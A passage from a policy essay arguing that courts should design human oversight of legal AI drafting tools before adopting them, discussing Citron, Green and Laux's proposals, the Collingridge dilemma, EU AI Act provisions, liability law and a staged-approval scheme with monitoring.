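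Until December 2027, a court that buys a drafting assistant will have to obtain most of these protections through its contract. It can require error rates, logs, advance notice of updates and a right to suspend the tool. A court that waits for the Act may by then have signed a five-year contract without them.

### The argument for advance design

The case for designing oversight before use rests on three premises:

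1. Reviewers need information, time and authority to catch a legal AI system's errors, and these depend mainly on the system's design and the institution's staffing.
2. Once an institution has adopted a system, its contracts, software and habits make those arrangements harder to change.
3. Legal errors can spread before anyone corrects them, because later decisions rely on earlier ones.

An institution should therefore decide how people will oversee a legal AI system, and give them what they need to do it, before it starts using the system.

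The first premise has the most support. If a court receives 12,000 undefended invoice claims a year and properly checking each AI decision takes 10 minutes, the checks require 2,000 hours, more than one full-time clerk can work. If the court budgets only 400 hours, each claim gets two minutes. A more conscientious clerk cannot solve this, because extra time on one claim means less for another, so the court determines the quality of review when it sets the budget.

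Designers can also reduce the number of errors a reviewer has to catch, as Garfield did by making its software unable to propose case law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on a more general form of this idea, building legal rules and methods into AI systems themselves. The paper presents this approach as a complement to regulation rather than a substitute for it.

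The second premise is true of some safeguards but not others. When Wisconsin's Supreme Court added its warning to the COMPAS reports, the corrections department was already using the program, and replacing it would have been disruptive. But Judges Neals and Wingate tightened their office procedures within about three months of withdrawing their faulty orders. A court with enough staff can add a second reader fairly quickly. It is much harder to obtain logs that the software never recorded, or error rates that the supplier never agreed to disclose.

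The third premise also needs a limit. An order to pay an undisputed invoice usually contains little reasoning and guides no later case, while an appeal judgment can bind many courts. In India, the appellate tribunal repeated six false authorities from the ruling under appeal. A research tool could later retrieve such a judgment from a genuine database and present its invented law as reliable.

If all three premises hold, oversight added later tends to cost more, may lack some of the evidence it needs, and comes too late for the people whose cases the system has already decided. The premises do not prove that an institution can never add oversight later.

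### Three proposals for institutions

The legal scholar Danielle Citron made an early version of this argument in *Technological Due Process*, a 2008 article on American government agencies. One of her main examples was Colorado's computer system for public benefits. Programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the software, so caseworkers who relied on it could refuse benefits to people legally entitled to them. In effect, the programmers had changed the law without the public procedures normally required for new rules.

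Citron wanted agencies to test their systems before and after launch, publish the source code, and create review boards through which the public could comment on design and testing. For individual cases, she proposed an audit trail showing which rules the computer had applied. Officials who hear appeals would receive training on automation bias and have to explain in detail why they had relied on a computer's decision. The audit trail must be in place from the start, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it after the decision.

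Ben Green, who carried out the risk score experiments with Yiling Chen, is more doubtful about the human reviewer. In a 2022 article, he examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can do harm by making a faulty tool seem safe and letting the agency and its supplier blame the person who approved the output. The economist Johannes Walter makes a similar point in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

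Green would move the main decision from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. It could adopt the tool only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification through a democratic process. The EU AI Act does not require comparable public approval, and Article 14 does not expressly require experiments showing that overseers catch errors in practice.

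Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. His 2023 article on "institutionalised distrust" borrows from the way democracies limit their officials' power. His six principles require overseers to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively, have restricted powers, answer to courts and other bodies, and work transparently. A panel that supervises a drafting assistant could follow these principles by rotating its members, publishing its reasons for approving or suspending the tool, and letting lawyers challenge its decisions.

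These proposals address different failures. Citron's audit trail helps someone challenge a particular decision, Green's evidence requirement can stop a court from adopting a tool that its judges cannot supervise, and Laux's rules help if the supervisors become careless or too close to the supplier. A court could use all three for a drafting assistant that proposes reasons in disputed cases. A public test and a log would probably be enough for a citation checker that only reports missing cases.

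Each proposal needs adjustment for courts. A detailed audit trail might expose a judge's private deliberations, so normally only an appeal court or an independent auditor should have access to it. Democratic approval could let a government majority choose the tools for judges who hear cases against the government. A legislature could avoid this by setting public criteria and leaving the choice of product to an independent body. Limited terms would suit the members of an oversight panel but not the judges.

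### Objections from foresight, ageing rules and professional liability

The main difficulty with early regulation is now called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

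The dilemma supports the second premise because it implies that late changes will be difficult. But it weakens the conclusion, because an institution can't design good oversight for uses it does not foresee. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT's release, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. A regulator in 2021 could hardly have predicted how many people without lawyers would soon ask chatbots to draft their court papers.

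Some safeguards don't require such predictions. Whatever a drafting assistant turns out to do, the court will need a record of its output, a way to reject that output and someone with the power to stop the tool. Regulators need more foresight to decide which tools should be subject to the heaviest duties, and they should expect to make mistakes. The Act allows the Commission to amend the list in Annex III under certain conditions, so not every correction requires a new law.

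A related objection is that detailed requirements quickly become outdated. A rule requiring three minutes of review for each citation may waste time once automatic lookups become reliable, and could do harm by forcing people to second-guess software that is more accurate than they are. Technical standards can also arrive too late. The Digital Omnibus delayed the duties for court tools by 16 months, partly because the standards were not ready, while suppliers continued to release new models.

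Rules about results should last longer than rules about methods. A court could require that its process, including any human review, leave no more than one serious error in 1,000 decisions on invoice claims. The supplier and the court could then change how they divide the work between software and clerks as the technology improved. But this works only where the court can measure the errors, as it can for undefended invoice claims. For custody or sentencing, the rules would have to specify parts of the process, such as requiring a judge to read the file before opening the software's draft.

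Defenders of after-the-fact law can point out that lawyers have for centuries faced professional discipline, negligence claims and the loss of clients, and that appeals have corrected judges' mistakes. A judge deciding a negligence claim can ask what a careful lawyer would have done with the tools available at the time, without waiting for a legislature to update a technical rule. Requiring approval for every new product could also keep useful tools from people who cannot afford a lawyer.

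But professional regulation has always combined punishment with controls applied in advance. Lawyers must usually pass examinations and obtain a licence before they advise clients, and many must carry insurance. Discipline works partly because these controls have already identified the person responsible. Law applied after the fact also works poorly when a software fault affects thousands of small claims, because most of the people affected may never find the error and few could afford to sue.

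European liability law will not fill this gap soon. Bauer notes that the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, leaving a revised Product Liability Directive that member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. That directive makes it easier to prove that a product was defective and caused harm. But it covers only injury, damage to property and lost data, so someone whose only loss was a failed legal claim would have to rely on other law.

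Law that responds to errors after they happen is most useful where a known professional is responsible, the opposing party can see the error, and money can repair the damage. A law firm's research tool often meets these conditions, but a judge's drafting assistant usually does not, because the parties cannot see the draft and the judge's decision takes effect even if it is wrong.

### Staged approval and continued monitoring

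An institution can respond to the Collingridge dilemma by learning about a tool while its use is still small enough to change. Collingridge recommended decisions that people could easily correct. A court could apply this to a drafting assistant by permitting its use in stages, with conditions for moving to the next stage.

| Stage | How the court uses the drafting assistant | Condition for moving on |
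|---|---|---|
| Closed cases | Drafts decisions in finished invoice claims, and experienced judges check them | No serious error in 300 claims |
| Parallel use | Judges decide live claims first, then compare their decisions with the drafts | The drafts add something useful, and judges can explain the differences |
| Limited use | A few courts use the drafts for undefended claims, with planted errors to test the reviewers | Reviewers catch enough planted errors in the time available |
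| Wider use | All courts may use it for the same task, while judges recheck a random sample | Approval expires after two years, or when the supplier changes the model |

The last stage still needs monitoring because testing before launch can miss an error rate that is low but affects many claims. If 300 tested claims contain no serious error, the true error rate is probably below about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a system with 100,000 claims a year, a rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 1,000 wrong drafts a year. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 claims without a serious error. Few courts could check that many before launch, but they could do it in a year by rechecking 60 claims a week.

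The AI Act provides a partial basis for introducing AI tools into courts in stages. Each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox working by 2 August 2027, in which suppliers test new systems for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. Suppliers may also test the high-risk systems listed in Annex III in real conditions outside a sandbox. The Act generally requires the informed consent of the people affected by these tests, which matters in court because a litigant might otherwise feel unable to refuse. After release, suppliers of high-risk systems must monitor them under a written plan, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for that plan by 2 September 2027. These rules do not require a court to introduce a tool in stages, so the court or its governing body would have to add that requirement.

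Staged approval answers much of the objection about foresight, because nobody has to predict every use before the first pilot. It also lets an institution revise its requirements when a new model arrives. But it makes introducing a system slower and more expensive, and the people whose cases fall in the early stages bear more of the risk. The court should therefore begin with claims in which a mistake is easy to reverse, and give people a quick human decision if they object. The court also can't stage the approval of a chatbot that litigants, or judges acting privately, already use.

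Monitoring is useful only if the court can act on the results. If one clerk can handle four times as many claims with the drafting assistant, the court may be tempted to dismiss three of its four clerks. If a serious fault then appeared, the court would have to either keep using a tool it no longer trusted or leave three-quarters of the claims undecided. Before using the assistant more widely, the court should decide how many trained people it will keep and have them regularly handle some claims without the software.
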